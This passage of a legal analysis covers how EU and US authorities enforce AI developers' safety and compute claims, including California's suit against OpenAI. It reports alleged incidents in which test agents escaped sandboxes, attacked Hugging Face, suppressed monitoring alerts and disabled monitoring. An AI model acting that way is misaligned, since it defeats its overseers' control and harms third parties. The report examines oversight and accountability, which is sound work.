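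The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million, and $60 million for Alder, which has revenue of $2 billion. Because negligence is enough for a fine, Alder couldn't necessarily excuse Kestrel's wrong compute figure by showing that nobody meant to deceive. The Commission could argue that Alder was negligent because nobody asked the reinforcement-learning team.

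An evaluation would be more useful for checking Kestrel's safety claims than for checking Merlin's compute. Testers with access to a model can measure how often it refuses dangerous requests, but its scores are a poor guide to how much compute was used to train it. To establish Merlin's compute, the Commission would have to request Alder's chip records and invoices. Article 51 also lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk on the basis of equivalent capabilities, without settling the compute figure.

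Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, he argues that an order to stop using a system until someone proves it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine.

The AI Office may not have enough people to follow many cases this far. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found that the office's projected staff and budget appeared inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

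### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers and describes dealing with the office at first hand. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that seems to be when the public learned of them. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), Huxiu's legal commentary on unreleased models, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them on 29 August.

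Mondaq describes two groups of questions, one of which covered the safety and security of models, independent outside evaluations, and how providers monitor models after release. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but the Commission has not published a full list.

The AI Office sent the other group of requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. It asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with European copyright rules. A missing summary is about the easiest gap for a regulator to find, because the regulator only has to look at the company's website. The safety questions are more relevant to the gaps in Alder's system card, because an accurate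 answer about monitoring would have to mention that the biology filter is off for business customers.

According to Mondaq's description, neither group specifically asked for compute figures. But Mätzler writes that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which they can hardly do without calculating their compute. Providers of models with systemic risk also received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

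The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may have made a reply sound optional. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request about certain AI systems that the office supervises, although the Commission can fine it for a false answer. For models, however, both Mondaq and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, report that the Commission can fine a provider for refusing to answer.

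No answers to the requests appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether any revealed a false declaration. Neither Mondaq nor Huxiu reports that the Commission has published its list of models with systemic risk or designated a model on its own initiative.

### How insiders and customers can start a case

The engineer who reported Merlin could use one of three channels that the AI Office has opened. Help Net Security describes who may use each:

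| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymous? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff | Yes | Models and systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Companies that build a system on another company's model | No | The model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 |
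| General complaint (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | No | Systems that the AI Office supervises, excluding duties under Articles 53 to 55 |

The office can use the whistleblower tool's secure inbox to ask the engineer follow-up questions without learning their name. This is particularly useful for a compute declaration, because the office can ask where Alder keeps the worksheet and then request exactly that document. If the team is small, though, Alder might guess from the details of the request who had talked.

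A business that builds its own service on Kestrel could file a downstream complaint if it noticed that the biology filter was off. It would have to show that it qualifies to complain, explain its case and sign the form. Where possible, it would also include supporting evidence, such as a record of requests that the filter should have blocked. According to Mondaq, a complaint doesn't establish liability but can give the AI Office a reason to open an inquiry.

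People who only chat with Kestrel are in a weaker position because they aren't downstream providers, and the general complaint tool doesn't cover the duties on model documentation. If one of them noticed the same problem, their best option might be to tell a business customer or a journalist.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An accountant who sees chip invoices probably isn't one of these employees, but California's general whistleblower law protects workers who report suspected breaches of the law to a government agency.

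### What American states can punish

California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, both for such statements and for failing to follow their own published frameworks. Because the law has a good-faith exemption, the state also has to find out what the developer knew, such as when Alder's managers learned that the biology filter was off.

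Illinois will be able to look for such problems before anyone complains. According to Huxiu, the state's law, passed in July 2026, lists developing a model among its triggers and requires annual third-party audits. How much the audits reveal will depend on the period they cover. If Alder turned its filter back on in December and the auditor examined only the settings on one day in January, she would miss the four months when the filter was off.

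Several states already use general consumer law. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) served a subpoena on OpenAI under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. In a civil complaint, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring ChatGPT's users that the product was safe. Such laws are useful because they don't depend on a compute threshold or a list of required documents, so a misleading sentence on a website may be enough for authorities to act.

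The Hugging Face attack led more states to get involved. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states, in a letter dated 4 August, that the company had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was secure and isolated. The Attorney General also wrote that OpenAI had let the agent run without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk cyber activity.

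### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California became the first state to sue over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state contrasts the company's assurances with its conduct:

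| Assurance the state attributes to OpenAI | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| Experimental tests took place under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources |
| OpenAI monitored its models robustly | By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
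| Sandboxes were strong enough to prevent damage outside | Agents escaped, attacked Hugging Face and later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure |

The state makes these allegations on "information and belief", and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on them. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. In a passage of the complaint quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's report in early October that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

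In its complaint, the state says OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint's introduction doesn't give the total number of tests or define a loss of control, so the 80 could include both serious attacks and brief visits to a forbidden website. Even so, if the figure is accurate, it would be hard to reconcile with a general assurance that sandboxes keep models contained.

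The dates of the assurances will also matter. Huxiu, citing an investigation by security experts, reports that OpenAI staff noticed agents communicating with one another in May and June and allowed training to continue. If so, a promise of constant oversight might have been honest in March but would be much harder to defend in late June.

One of the state's two legal claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To decide whether a practice is fraudulent, courts generally ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. This could make the case easier for the state than one under SB 53, which has a good-faith exemption. The complaint's title doesn't cite SB 53, but a breach of another law can also count as an unlawful practice under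 the Unfair Competition Law.

California's other claim is public nuisance, which means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. This claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so it could succeed even if the court found every assurance too vague to be misleading.

The state wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million people misled, they would come to $5 billion.

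OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He cited OpenAI's technical reports, the independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. His claim about other labs has some support. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR and similar organisations have testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor test models, or on prompts to restrain them. But if OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, the promise was misleading whatever other companies do.

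Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served an investigative subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the office and will continue to do so.

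In Europe, the Commission could fine a model provider for an incomplete answer without first proving that the provider's declaration was false. California has taken its dispute with OpenAI to court, where lawyers can question the company's staff under oath and a judge can order it to produce internal records. Those records might show what OpenAI knew when it gave each assurance, but getting them could take a long time. Attorney General Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

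### Models that nobody has released

European law may not have covered the models behind the Hugging Face attack. Huxiu points to three definitions in the AI Act. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions suggest that a developer has no duties to test, document or secure a model it never intends to release.

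However, the duty to notify the Commission about a large model can begin well before any release. One of the Act's recitals exempts a developer's own model only if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others, and people's rights aren't affected. If Alder's staff used an unreleased model to write most of the code for Kestrel's chat service, the Commission could argue that this work was essential to the service. Huxiu accepts that the law leaves room for interpretation, and cites a Euractiv report that labs' internal models may soon come under the EU's safety rules.

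American state laws partly address this. Large developers already send California reports on risks from internal use, and according to Huxiu, Illinois's annual audits could give outsiders some indirect control over what happens before release.

California's lawsuit avoids the problem because neither of its claims depends on whether OpenAI had released the models. But the state could sue because agents had attacked other organisations and OpenAI had spoken publicly about its testing. Prosecutors would have much less basis for a case against a developer that said nothing about its internal models and had not yet harmed anyone.

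### Records in another country

Stan reports that the EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. If Alder is an American company, the Commission can still send it a request and fine it for a misleading reply. But European officials can't simply enter a data centre in Texas to compare the reply with the chip logs.

Authorities' powers also differ between models and systems. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own model. Mondaq lists no similar power for the models themselves. On this account, the office might be able to visit Alder to learn why the filter on Kestrel's chat service was off, but it would have to rely on written answers and model tests in a dispute about Kestrel's compute.

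The Commission's strongest leverage over a foreign company is its power to restrict access to the European market. If Alder refuses to explain its figure, the Commission can restrict sales of the model in the EU. This threat should work against a developer with many European customers, but a company that sells nothing there can ignore it.

### Vague promises and candid reports

Authorities can punish a broken promise only if they can establish what it meant, and establishing that was the difficulty in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A cautious lawyer may advise Alder to reduce its risk of a penalty under SB 53 by replacing "a filter screens all questions about biology" with "we use appropriate filters". Customers would learn less from the new wording, and it would be much harder to breach.

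Companies often defend words such as "robust" as sales talk that no reasonable person would treat as a factual claim. California's lawsuit may show whether deception law can limit this tactic. The alleged promise of constant oversight is easier to test, because weeks of missed warning signs would contradict it.

Penalties can also discourage companies from reporting their own failures. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's count of loss-of-control incidents, its October report about disabled monitoring and a later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. In September, OpenAI had published an incident disclosure framework that promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Its lawyers might now ask whether each uncertain report will be used against the company in a complaint.

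AI companies were slow to disclose incidents even before California sued. Reuters reports that OpenAI and others often revealed agents' breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Removing the penalties would therefore not guarantee candour. California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so companies face legal risk if they stay silent, too.

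A better approach would be to punish concealment more severely than the original mistake. Alder could face little or no penalty if it told regulators and customers about the disabled filter within days of discovering it. If a manager knew and kept repeating the old claim, each repetition could count as a separate violation. European law allows some of this, since the size of a fine depends partly on how long a breach lasted. Developers would have a stronger reason to report early if the Commission published in advance how much a prompt report would reduce the fine.
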